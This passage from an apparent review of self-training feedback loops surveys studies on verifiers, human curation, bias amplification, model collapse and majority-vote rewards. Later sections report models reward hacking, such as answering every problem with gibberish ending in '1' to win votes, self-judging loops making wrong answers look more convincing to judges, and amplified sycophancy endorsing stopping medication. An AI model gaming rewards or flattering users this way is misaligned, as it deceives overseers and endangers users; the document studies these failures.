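The guarantee is also weak for long texts. If no token in a 200-token answer is more than 90% likely, the probability of the whole answer is at most 0.9^200, or about 7 in 10 billion. With c that small, the bound would rule nothing out unless each round used roughly a billion samples.

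### A judge that stays the same

If the judge is separate from the model and never changes, the loop can no longer reinforce the judge's errors, but it can still pass them on to the model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked this out for linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight-line relation to data. The model estimates the numbers that define the true relation, then generates artificial data from its estimate. An outside judge, called a verifier, accepts or rejects each data point, and the model fits a new estimate to the accepted points.

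The verifier has its own estimate of the relation, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center", and accepts points close enough to what this estimate predicts. They prove that, for a suitable choice of inputs, each round moves the model's estimate a fixed fraction of the way toward that centre, apart from random noise. If the number of accepted points per round keeps growing, the noise shrinks to zero and the model's estimate converges to the centre. A stricter verifier makes it converge faster, but to the same centre.

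Suppose that the true value is 10, the verifier's centre is 9, and each round halves the model's distance from the centre. A model that starts at 12 moves to 10.5, 9.75, 9.38 and 9.19. Its error falls from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0.25, but rises to about 0.6 in the third round and 0.8 in the fourth, on its way to 1. Stopping after the second round would give the most accurate model, though even the final model is better than the original. Whether a biased verifier helps or harms a model in the long run depends on how accurate the model is at the start. If the same verifier trains a model that starts at 10.5, the error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the first round but then rises towards 1, leaving the model worse than it began.

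Yi and colleagues point out that filtering helps at first because it removes random error, even when it adds some bias. If the verifier is unbiased, the model keeps getting closer to the truth. If the verifier is mildly biased, the early gains level off or reverse, and if it is strongly biased, the model gets worse.

A similar pattern appeared in a small image generator that began with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, a separate network picked the most realistic tenth of the generated pictures for each digit, and the generator trained on those. On a measure of distance from real pictures, where lower is better, the best version scored 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real pictures. When the judging network was trained on fewer real pictures, the generator stopped improving early or got worse.

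This theorem doesn't apply to a self-judging loop, because the centre moves with the model. It applies, at least as an analogy, when developers freeze an early copy of the model as the judge. The trained model would then drift toward the frozen copy's preferences.

### Choosing favourites from a batch

The selection can also come from people. Some image generators show a user four pictures, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures find their way into the training data of later models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this loop. In their model, the chance that the user picks a given output from K candidates is

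e^(its reward) / sum of e^(reward) over all K candidates

The next model trains on the picks. As K grows, its probabilities approach

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward)

This is He and colleagues' formula at β = 1, except that the reward can now be any number. Repeating the step for t rounds has the same effect as one round of reinforcement learning with the penalty β set to 1/t. The loop gradually removes the penalty's restraint, although nobody has given the model a reward to maximise.

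Even a very weak preference eventually dominates a model's output. Suppose a model writes two styles equally often, and the reward for the first is higher by 0.1. In a direct comparison, users would choose the first style only 52.5% of the time. If they choose from large batches, the first style still makes up about 73% of the output after 10 rounds and 95% after 30. With only two candidates at a time, reaching 95% takes about 60 rounds. Small batches slow the process because an output can become at most K times as likely in one round when users choose among K candidates.

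Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^(reward) rises as long as the model's outputs differ in reward. They also prove that the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward available at the start, so its outputs no longer vary in reward.

Their experiments with images show that a reward can create a bias that is not part of its definition. They trained a generator on CIFAR-10, and in each round it produced 50,000 pictures, of which they kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator came to produce almost nothing but airplanes, as expected. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its label, whatever the label was. The frequencies of the ten categories still grew more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of picture than others. A judge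 of essays could have a similar effect if it rewarded clarity and rated essays on some subjects, or with some opinions, as clearer than others.

Fresh data limits the drift but does not remove it. If half of each round's training data comes from the original distribution, the favoured answer that starts at 40% settles at about 60%, rather than approaching 100%, under the update above with a reward of 1 for that answer. Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far a model can move from its original distribution, but only if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training mix, which is a quarter when users choose among four. In their experiment with the classifier's confidence, adding real pictures kept the ten categories roughly even, while the average reward still rose before levelling off. Deliberate manipulation is harder to resist. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with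 Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the loop when attackers tampered with the selection.

### Learners that teach the next learner

Cognitive scientists studied a similar process, called iterated learning, before language models existed. One person learns a small artificial language from examples and then produces examples for the next person. Which features of the language survive depends partly on how easy they are to learn. In the mathematical version, each learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible rule before the learner sees any data, and combines it with the examples using Bayes' rule. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) explains that a chain of such learners converges to the prior, whatever examples the first learner saw.

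Repeated learning can reproduce the prior or amplify it, depending on how learners choose a rule. Suppose there are two rules, A and B, with prior probabilities of 60% and 40%. Each learner sees two examples, and each example fits the previous learner's rule 80% of the time and otherwise fits the other rule. If learners choose at random according to their updated probabilities, A's long-run share is 60%, the same as in the prior. If they always choose the more probable rule, they switch from A to B only when both examples fit B, which happens 4% of the time, but switch from B to A when at least one example fits A, which happens 36% of the time. A's long-run share is then 36/(36 + 4), or 90%. Picking the best candidate in a self-training loop has a similar effect.

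*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applied this framework to language models that learn from their own or other models' output, and tested its predictions on several of them. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) summarises the result as a gradual amplification of subtle biases in the models' priors. The framework can be used to predict the direction of change from the starting model, and Ren and colleagues hope developers can use it to steer models toward biases they want, such as a preference for simpler rules.

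The experiments are less direct evidence about training. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) notes that Ren and colleagues passed the examples along in prompts, so the model's weights didn't change. The paper instead fine-tunes each generation on 50,000 passages from the previous one. This is far more material than experiments with people typically use, which should slow the amplification but not eliminate it. Neural networks are also far from ideal Bayesian learners, so the exact end point of the mathematical chain poorly predicts where a real model will end up.

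### What real training does differently

The formulas for the majority vote treat each question separately, as if it were repeated every round. In He and colleagues' main experiments, the model went through about 17,000 questions once, so its probabilities on a single question could not compound in that way. Any effect that built up over the run must have spread between questions through the shared weights, a process the formulas do not describe. A habit learned on some questions could spread to others where it does more harm, but useful habits can spread too.

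Developers also take small steps in each round and often stop before the model reaches the optimum for the current reward. He and colleagues' default setup had no penalty for moving away from the old model, so the learning rate and the number of steps limited the change. Adding a penalty with β = 0.005 postponed the collapse by only about 40 steps. This fits the formula, in which a fully optimised round at that value of β can multiply the odds by e^200.

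The theories also keep the direction of selection constant, whereas a real judge's errors vary from prompt to prompt. Ferbach and colleagues use a fixed reward, Yi and colleagues use a fixed verifier, and He and colleagues use a fixed favourite. In a self-judging loop, training also changes the judge, which may become better at spotting a mistake or begin to share it. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that convergence to a correct answer may not fit language, since language may have no single true model.

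The theorems describe what happens after many rounds, but many practical loops run for only a few. With large batches, the preference that wins 52.5% of comparisons moves an even split to just 57% after three rounds. A three-round experiment could easily miss a bias that would take over completely if the loop continued.

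## Training on one's own output without judging it

A loop can also train a model on everything it writes, with no judge, vote or user choosing among the answers. In the coat example, the share of answers giving the wrong price then stayed at 60%. A real loop keeps the error rate steady like this only if the text is a fair sample of what the model could have written and the training step reproduces the proportions in that text without exaggerating them.

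### Fair samples and best guesses

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, asked what happens when developers collect training data from an internet that already contains their models' output. Google researchers had already started watermarking machine translations so that their translation model would not be trained on its own output.

Their example is a program that tags photographs of women in healthcare, where the pictures don't show whether a woman is a doctor or a nurse. In the existing data, two thirds of the women are nurses. A program that tries to be right as often as possible tags every new photograph "nurse", and adding those tags to the training data raises the share of nurses. If a program instead picks tags at random in the proportions it has learned, it tags two thirds of the women as nurses, so the share doesn't change. The second program is right about 56%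 of the time, compared with 67% for the first, so developers who care about accuracy tend to build the first.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training procedure consistently calibrated if the bias of the model's output stays within some small amount δ of the bias in its training data. In each round, people label m new items and the model labels k. The researchers prove that the model's bias can then never exceed that of the original human data by more than

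δ × (m + k)/m

To derive this limit, let x be the excess bias in the data once the drift has settled. The model adds at most δ, so its labels have an excess of at most x + δ. These labels make up k/(m + k) of the new data, and the human labels have no excess, so in the worst case x = (x + δ) × k/(m + k). Solving for x + δ gives the limit. The model's excess bias can reach 5δ if it supplies 80% of the new labels, and 2δ if it supplies 50%.

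In their first experiment, half of a large set of small pictures showed dogs. The share of pictures that the classifier labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points when it supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. This classifier made its choices the same way as the program that tags everyone a nurse, so always picking the most likely label doesn't always amplify a bias. Taori and Hashimoto's explanation is that a network that fits every training label closely also reproduces the labels' proportions among pictures it can't tell apart.

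Bias did grow in a second experiment, on photographs of activities such as cooking. For activities where most of the people were women, about 70% of the human labels were female. The first model, after one round of ordinary training on human labels, already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when most of the labels were model-made and 95% when half were. Predictions for mostly male activities also shifted further toward men. In the mostly female activities, the loop added only 5 to 7 points to the 20 from ordinary training, although it could have added at most 10.

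For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared two ways of generating text. Beam search keeps several partial texts and looks for the most probable continuation. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. After 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks per text, a rough sign of repetition, had risen from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search and from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. The share of toxic texts fell by about 3 points with beam search and did not change with nucleus sampling. Most of the original sentences were not toxic, so searching for the most probable text made non-toxic text even more common.

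Much software samples between these extremes. The temperature setting (T) raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a value below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. At T = 0.8, a 60–40 choice between two tokens becomes about 62–38. If each model copied the last one's samples perfectly, ten rounds at that setting would turn 60–40 into 98–2, while at T = 1 the choice would stay at 60–40 on average. Fu and colleagues' reward for probable text performs the same operation, but temperature does it without a judge.

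### Seven traits copied over many cycles

The broadest test on recent language models comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits by training them on a small set of examples:

- mystical bliss
- superstitious optimism, which they call "lucky"
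- hopelessness
- sycophancy, or flattering agreement with the user
- misanthropy
- pessimism about the shares of the chip maker NVIDIA
- misalignment, in this case a habit of giving risky financial advice

In the supervised version, the model with the trait answered open-ended prompts asking for advice about work, health and everyday decisions. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model, which lacked the trait, on those answers. The resulting model answered the prompts for the next cycle, so the trait could pass from one cycle to the next only through the text. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a run as amplification if, in the fourth cycle or later, the trait score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. This threshold excludes noise in the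 scores but also misses slower growth.

Most traits faded or stayed level, but a few runs with very little data amplified a trait. A small Qwen model's score on the lucky trait rose with 24 starting examples and 30 or 40 answers per cycle, but with 26 starting examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. The bliss trait stayed roughly constant with 250 or 1,000 answers per cycle. In other runs that started with enough examples, it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing, so slow hidden growth of bliss is unlikely.

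The researchers also trained models on free-form documents instead of chat answers, to imitate machine-written text ending up in the training data for new models. Across four models and three traits, 12 of 270 trials met the definition of amplification.

The sample sizes suggest that chance played a part in these cases. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with under 2 in a sample of 1,000. An unrepresentative sample in an early cycle can therefore shift what every later model learns.

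Roe and colleagues tested this by repeating the supervised runs that had amplified a trait. When they kept the same first model and changed only the random numbers used afterwards, 43 of 170 repeats amplified the trait again. Hopelessness was amplified again in 36 of 60 repeats, compared with 7 of 110 for the other traits. Something about the first model must have favoured the growth of hopelessness, so chance in the later cycles doesn't fully explain the results.

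In repeats that also retrained the first model, only 1 of 170 amplified the trait. This is weaker evidence against amplification than it looks, because the retrained first model often never acquired the trait, leaving nothing to amplify. A few examples could make the difference. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples took the first model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly.

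The models usually became incoherent as the trait grew. The lucky model ended by printing little except emojis, and the hopeless ones apologised over and over or repeated single tokens. Roe and colleagues see this as a natural deterrent, since a developer would notice such a model and wouldn't release it. Their results for sycophancy make the deterrent look less dependable. In the runs where sycophancy grew, the answers became formulaic but stayed fluent, and they praised users for stopping medication or for replacing surgery with essential oils. A developer who checked only whether the text read well could miss the sycophancy.

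### A built-in preference for newer answers

Amplification became reliable when Roe and colleagues replaced imitation with preference training. In each cycle, they used DPO to train the latest model further on pairs of answers, with its own answer as the chosen one and the original model's as the rejected one. The lucky trait grew in every run with 80 or more pairs per cycle. Bliss also grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment very little. The answers stayed fairly coherent in most runs, although their sentences became much shorter.

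When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly persisted or faded. They grew in one case, which used 600 pairs per cycle and a learning rate that never decreased, but even then the scores stopped rising after the second cycle.

This experiment used no judge and always labelled the newer answer as the better one, to represent users who consistently like the latest version of a product. It shows what happens when every update pushes the model in the same direction, but it can't show whether a model judging its own answers would push in that direction.

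A simplified calculation shows why the starting point matters so much. Let D be the difference between the current model and the original in the logarithm of the odds that an answer shows the trait. The chosen and rejected answers differ by D, and training on them moves the model further in the same direction by some fraction g of that difference. The two designs then give

continuing from the latest model: new D = (1 + g) × old D

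restarting from the original: new D = g × old D

Continuing makes D grow for any positive g, whereas restarting makes it shrink unless g is at least 1. Suppose the original model shows a trait in 10% of its answers, the first trained model shows it in 20%, and g is 0.3. After five more cycles, the continuing model shows the trait in about 69% of its answers. A restarted model shows it in 12% after one cycle and 11% after two. More pairs and a higher learning rate would increase g, which fits the one exception among the restarted runs.

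Supervised fine-tuning doesn't amplify a trait in the same way, because it trains the model only to match the level of the trait in the examples. Continuing from the latest model should therefore have little effect by itself, and the results mostly bear this out. When Roe and colleagues kept training one model on its own documents without a preference step, they saw no significant amplification. Hopelessness did grow in some chat runs of this kind, but it also grew in runs that restarted instead of continuing from the latest model.

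An earlier study by Ren and colleagues suggests the same. Besides running experiments that passed examples along in prompts, they used DPO to train a model on its own answers. Roe and colleagues cite the result as evidence that such training increases a bias toward length.

### Biases the model already had

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found that bias grew much more clearly without any judge or preference step. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. To write its own version of each article, the model received the title and successive 64-token passages from the original, and produced the next 64 tokens after each passage. They trained the next model on the 1,518 results and continued the process for ten generations. A separate classifier sorted the articles by political leaning.

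Before any fine-tuning, GPT-2's articles were 46.8% right-leaning and 47.9% centrist. Training on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. It then climbed to 67.6% by the sixth generation and levelled off. The centrist share stayed near 35% during this climb, so right-leaning articles almost entirely replaced left-leaning ones rather than centrist ones. In one example, a critical report on Donald Trump's immigration policy had become praise of his character by the fourth generation.

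Wang and colleagues' results probably differ from Roe and colleagues' supervised runs partly because the models generated text differently. Wang and colleagues made GPT-2's output deterministic so that others could reproduce it, whereas Roe and colleagues drew random samples. Taori and Hashimoto predict drift when a model always gives its best guess. This may not fully explain the contrast, because an early draft of Wang and colleagues' paper reports the rightward shift with three ways of generating text.

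The origin of the bias also differs. Roe and colleagues implanted their traits and, in most supervised runs, restarted each cycle from a model without them. Starting from that model pulls the next one back toward neutral behaviour. GPT-2 was biased from the start, so even a fresh copy would have begun each generation with the bias.

The measurement is open to some doubt because the classifier was trained on real journalism, while GPT-2's text lost coherence over the generations and was largely incoherent by the tenth. The classifier agreed well with the outlets' ratings on ordinary articles, but a "right-leaning" label means less when the text is a string of fragments.

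A more recent experiment helps separate these explanations because it combined random sampling with a bias the model already had. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 human-written professional biographies, spread evenly over 28 occupations. The model then wrote a set of the same size, trained on it, and repeated this for five rounds. In one version it completed biographies from their first 30 tokens, and in the other it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples. The temperature was 0.9, at least for the completions, which by the earlier arithmetic sharpens probabilities slightly each round.

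The researchers measured gender bias by giving the model real biographies it had not trained on and having it choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician, for each one. They compared how often it chose correctly for men and for women, and combined the differences into one score, where 0 means no difference. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

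| Round | Gender gap, completed biographies | MMLU | Gender gap, whole biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 34% | 13.9 | 27% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before a model's general performance visibly declines. The first round supports this in both versions, as the gap widened by about 3 points while MMLU scores barely moved. The later rounds are less consistent. When the model wrote whole biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting value, but by then the model was guessing on MMLU and recognised occupations much less accurately. A model that guesses more makes similar mistakes for men and women, so the smaller gap may reflect lost ability more than fairness.

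Other measures were also mixed. On a separate test, the share of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to a gender-stereotyped sentence than to its counterpart fell from 58% to 56% in one version and rose to 59% in the other. A broader score for social bias rose in both versions.

The researchers report that bias also grew when each round restarted from an earlier model. This differs from the usual pattern for implanted traits and fits the idea that restarting gives little protection against a bias the starting model already has. They tested a model with half a billion weights, far fewer than commercial assistants have, and it may copy its own text less faithfully than a larger model would. None of these studies varied the sampling method, the origin of the bias and the model size one at a time, so their relative importance is still uncertain.

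### Losing rare content and adding real text

The loss of variety in model collapse, which Shumailov and others demonstrated in 2024, falls mainly on rare content and can happen even when every sample is fair. Imagine that one in a thousand of a model's answers recommends a little-known poet, and that each new model learns from 1,000 samples. There is a 37% chance that the first set of samples doesn't mention the poet at all. If the next model copies only what it sees, it will never recommend the poet again, and neither will its successors. (A real language model generalises from its examples and would keep some small probability.)

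Such losses happen by chance, and fair sampling leaves the poet's share unchanged on average because the poet gains in other runs. Bias amplification, by contrast, moves a model in a predictable direction, and it can happen without any loss of variety. In Roe and colleagues' preference training, the effective number of plausible next tokens at first rose as the lucky trait grew. That number fell sharply only in the three runs where coherence broke down.

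The usual measures of quality can miss both problems. Proskurina and colleagues saw perplexity improve in every round because they measured it on the model's own latest text, which was becoming easier to predict. Wang and colleagues also saw perplexity improve in GPT-2 while its articles became repetitive and disconnected.

Real text can limit both processes. The simple, invented example below shows its effect on bias, assuming that each round of training adds 2 percentage points to the bias in the training data. The first model learns only from human text, so its bias is 2 points higher than that of the text.

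| Training data in each round | Excess bias after ten rounds | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's text | 22 points | none short of 100% |
| 10% new human text, the rest from the latest model | 14 points | 20 points |
| 50% new human text, the rest from the latest model | 4 points | 4 points |
| The original human text and all models' text so far, in equal batches | 6 points | none, but growth keeps slowing |

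The last row resembles what happens if a developer adds new data to the old instead of replacing it. Gerstgrasser and others found in 2024 that this accumulation can prevent model collapse. In a 2026 summary of this and later work, Proskurina and colleagues write that enough human data can prevent or weaken collapse, and that the result depends on its proportion and on how the synthetic text is generated. If so, no single percentage of human text would be safe for every loop.

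An amount of human-labelled data that prevents collapse may still be too small to prevent amplification. If human labels make up 10% of each round's data in the healthcare example and the program tags everyone else as a nurse, the share of women labelled as doctors falls from 33% to about 3%. The human labels keep that share from falling to zero, which would be a full collapse, but the program still tags every new photograph "nurse".

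Wang and colleagues tried adding real text to their GPT-2 loop by keeping a random 10% of the real articles in each round. This limited both the rightward shift and the loss of quality when the original set was politically balanced. In a second experiment, where GPT-2 had started from centrist articles only, the bias grew despite the added text. In the 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that bias can keep growing even when a developer has brought collapse under control. They also found that bias growth and collapse correlated with changes in largely separate groups of neurons, although this correlation doesn't show that those neurons cause either problem.

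The failure with centrist articles is less surprising if training on real text moves a model toward the mix of views in that text. A one-sided mix would then move the model toward the bias.

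## Tasks with checkable answers

An outside check tests each answer separately, which adding real text does not do. An answer that fails earns no reward, however often the model gives it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works this way, and He and colleagues credit it with much of the recent progress of models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 in mathematics, programming and science.

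### How an answer key changes the update

For a mathematical problem, software compares the model's final answer with the key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming task, it runs the program on a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if the program passes. The update depends on how each reward compares with the model's average reward on the same question:

advantage = reward − average reward

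Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. In a small update, each answer's probability changes roughly in proportion to its probability times its advantage. In the coat example, the average reward is 0.3 with an answer key and 0.6 with a majority vote.

| Answer | Probability | Advantage with the key | Direction and size of change | Advantage with the vote | Direction and size of change |
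|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (wrong) | 60% | −0.3 | −0.18 | +0.4 | +0.24 |
| $96 (right) | 30% | +0.7 | +0.21 | −0.6 | −0.18 |
| Others (wrong) | 10% | −0.3 | −0.03 | −0.6 | −0.06 |

The answer key breaks the loop because the model's confidence in $100 has no effect on the reward. If each round reaches the optimum, it multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^(1/β), the same factor by which the majority vote multiplied the odds of the most frequent answer. At β = 1, the probability of the right answer, $96, rises from 30% to 54%, 76% and 90% in three rounds.

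Even a perfect answer key has no effect when all the sampled answers to a question are wrong. Each reward then equals the average of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If the right answer has a probability of 1%, about 92% of sets of eight samples will not include it, and training does not penalize the wrong answers in those sets. The model also learns nothing from a question if all the answers are right. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, therefore recommends filtering out questions that are too easy or too hard.

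### The gap between solving and checking

Without a key, a self-training loop can still improve if the model is better at recognising a right answer than at producing one. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, use a definition of this generation-verification gap that goes back to Song and others:

gap = accuracy of the answer a verifier picks from n samples − accuracy of a single sample

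The verifier can be an answer key, the model itself or a vote. In the coat example, a single sample is right 30% of the time. A key picks the right answer whenever it appears among ten samples, which happens 97% of the time, so its gap is 67 percentage points. A vote over many samples always picks the wrong answer, $100, so its gap is −30 points.

A vote's gap can be positive on average but negative on many questions. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the average gap started at 18 points, which was the most the loop could gain, and fell to 2 points after three rounds. On the 40 questions where the model favoured a wrong answer, the gap was negative from the start.

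The gap is large for tasks where a solution is hard to find but easy to test. Suppose you have to make 75 from the numbers 4, 7 and 25. Finding an expression takes some trial and error, but anyone can check that (7 − 4) × 25 = 75. Formal proofs are a more extreme case, since a proof may take months to find but a proof checker can check it line by line. Chen and colleagues write that systems built around proof checkers can repair their proofs over many rounds with almost no risk of accepting a wrong step as an improvement.

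For many mathematical questions, such as the price of the coat, checking an answer is not much easier than finding it unless someone supplies an answer key, because checking means solving the problem again.

He and colleagues tested a loop on number puzzles like the one above, using two small Qwen models and 4,000 puzzles. The model wrote expressions and then judged whether each one reached the target. After training, it solved far more puzzles than a model trained with a reward for probable text. Around step 200, the model began to write expressions that it wrongly approved, and the share of correct rewards fell. That share then recovered to somewhat above half, while the true success rate kept rising. He and colleagues group this method with external rewards, but the model being trained gave the verdicts. The experiment shows that a loop with no outside check can improve where checking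 is easy, even if the judge makes many mistakes.

### Mathematics with the key withheld

Shafayat and colleagues compared majority-vote training with training on an answer key. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, wrote 32 solutions to each problem. The three training sets were 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, 919 from past AIME exams (an American competition for school students), and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection of mostly competition problems. They then tested the models on competition problems outside the training sets.

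Training on the vote worked surprisingly well, roughly doubling the original model's accuracy at its best point on all three sets. On MATH and AIME, it matched training on the answer key. On DAPO, the two methods improved accuracy at a similar rate at first, but training on the vote peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that training on the key eventually reached. The model trained on votes then got much worse, while the one trained on the key kept slowly improving.

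As accuracy fell, the reward jumped. By step 1,200 the model was answering every problem with incoherent text followed by the final answer 1. If all 32 solutions end in 1, they agree and all receive the full reward, whatever the problem. An answer key would have rewarded this behaviour only on problems whose answer is 1.

This failure differs from the one in the coat example, where the vote strengthens a wrong answer that the model already favoured on that question. The model presumably favoured the answer 1 on very few of these problems at the start, but training led it to give that answer to all of them. The convergence theorem for majority votes doesn't describe this kind of reward hacking.

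In another experiment, the researchers had the original model vote once on every DAPO problem, stored the results, and trained on those fixed labels. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as the peak with the moving vote. The stored labels contained the original model's mistakes, but the model in training could no longer raise its reward by changing the vote. The moving vote therefore seems to cause the collapse, while errors in the labels limit how much the model can learn.

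Collapse also depended on how difficult the problems were. When the researchers trained the model on only the easiest third of DAPO, it did not collapse in three passes through the data. They chose the easy problems either with an answer key or by how strongly the samples agreed, and the choice of method made little difference. The average reward soon reached about 0.9, so the model could gain little from more agreement. The researchers expect that collapse could still happen with longer training, and it did happen on the full MATH set after more than two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was also stable on MATH and collapsed on DAPO, with mixed results on AIME.

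### Five rewards that rise and fall

A majority vote is one of several rewards that a loop can compute from the model alone. He et al. call these intrinsic rewards and tested five: the vote, the probability of the whole text, and three measures of how certain the model is of its next token. With each, accuracy on competition problems first rose and then fell. They also varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly all the settings eventually failed, and even the most stable ones lasted only about 1,000 steps.

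The models failed in different ways, depending on how their rewards were calculated. The probability of a text shrinks with every token, so rewarding it led to very short answers. Adding easily predicted tokens can raise average certainty, and models rewarded for this average padded their answers with repetition. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a reward called self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread, peaked between steps 40 and 60. The answers then shrank to about 100 tokens, and accuracy in mathematics fell to nearly zero.

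He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematical problems, with a reward based on the average log-probability of the tokens. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether that answer was right or wrong. The model switched from a wrong answer to the right one on two problems and from right to wrong on one. The outcome depended mostly on whether the sample with the highest reward was usually correct. These figures don't apply directly to majority votes, but they show that hardening also happens in practice when a model is rewarded for probable text.

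More training data made the loop less stable. The runs that tested this all used majority votes and lasted 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. With a set of 32 problems, the model trained on each one 600 times, while with 16,384 it trained on most of them only once. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512.

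The model's samples on the 32 problems still soon agreed almost completely. But it seems to have learned these answers as isolated facts, and its output changed only about half as much as with 512 problems. Its accuracy on other problems improved even when nearly all the votes on the 32 were wrong. "Stable" here means that the model kept its general ability, not that the loop corrected the wrong answers in the training set.

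The original model's strength affects how long such a loop lasts. He et al. compared seven models from three families, counting a model as collapsed once its vote-based rewards agreed with the answer key less than 1% of the time. The first model collapsed after 34 steps and the last after 383. When trained with an answer key instead, the first model to collapse improved by 0.4 percentage points on AIME 2024, and the last improved by 17. The other five models fell between these two on both measures. Voting therefore tends to work longest on the models that would gain most from training with an answer key.

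### Wrong answers that pass the judge

The judge in a loop can also read each answer and decide whether it is correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) tested the effect of training a model on such verdicts in grade-school mathematics. In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 word problems and judged them without an answer key. Zhou then trained the model with DPO, using an answer it had approved as the chosen one and an answer it had disapproved as the rejected one. After two rounds, Zhou used the key to score the model on 1,319 other problems.

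The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the true accuracy stayed at about 20%. This means that out of 100 answers, the judge approved at least 51 of the 79 wrong ones before training and at least 74 of the 80 wrong ones after it.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou had made the model answer without its usual reasoning, in order to leave room for errors. The approval rate can be written as

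approval = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × w

where a is the model's accuracy, m the share of right answers that the judge rejects, and w the share of wrong answers that it approves. Subtracting the accuracy gives

approval − accuracy = (1 − a) × w − a × m

Since w is at most 1 and m is at least 0, the difference cannot exceed 1 − a. A judge can overstate a model's accuracy only by approving wrong answers, and these make up a fraction 1 − a of all answers. The limit before training also applies afterwards as long as accuracy doesn't fall, and in these experiments accuracy stayed roughly the same.

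| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics without reasoning | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics without reasoning | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics with reasoning | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

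The problem is therefore worst where a model is often wrong, such as at the edge of its ability. But the gap can be small even when the judge misses many errors. In the third row, the judge still approved 54% of the wrong answers after training, and the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers.

The loop made the model's wrong answers harder to recognise, though not more frequent, even for judges that had played no part in the training. The share of wrong answers approved rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama model, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen model. The approved wrong answers were shorter than before and looked tidy, but their arithmetic was wrong. The judges did much better when they had to write down their own answer before comparing it with the model's.

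This outcome doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the approval rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and hardly changed or fell slightly in the other two. The core experiments also cover only school mathematics and relatively small models.

### What a real check can miss

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and checking the answer against a key won't reveal this. A solution might include the false step 9 × 5 = 50 and still end with the correct total of 45. If the loop trains the model on the whole solution, that includes the false step.

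In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, Zhang (2026) added checks on the reasoning. Software recalculated the arithmetic steps it could find in each solution, looked for quantities whose values changed without explanation, and rejected impossible results such as a negative number of people. At the start, these checks rejected about 34% of the solutions that had the right final answer. Zhang then ran five rounds of fine-tuning on grade-school problems with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and compared several ways of selecting solutions.

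| What selected the solutions | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: one random solution per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 78.1% | 73.2% |
| Majority vote | 80.5% | 84.0% | 86.1% | 85.1% |
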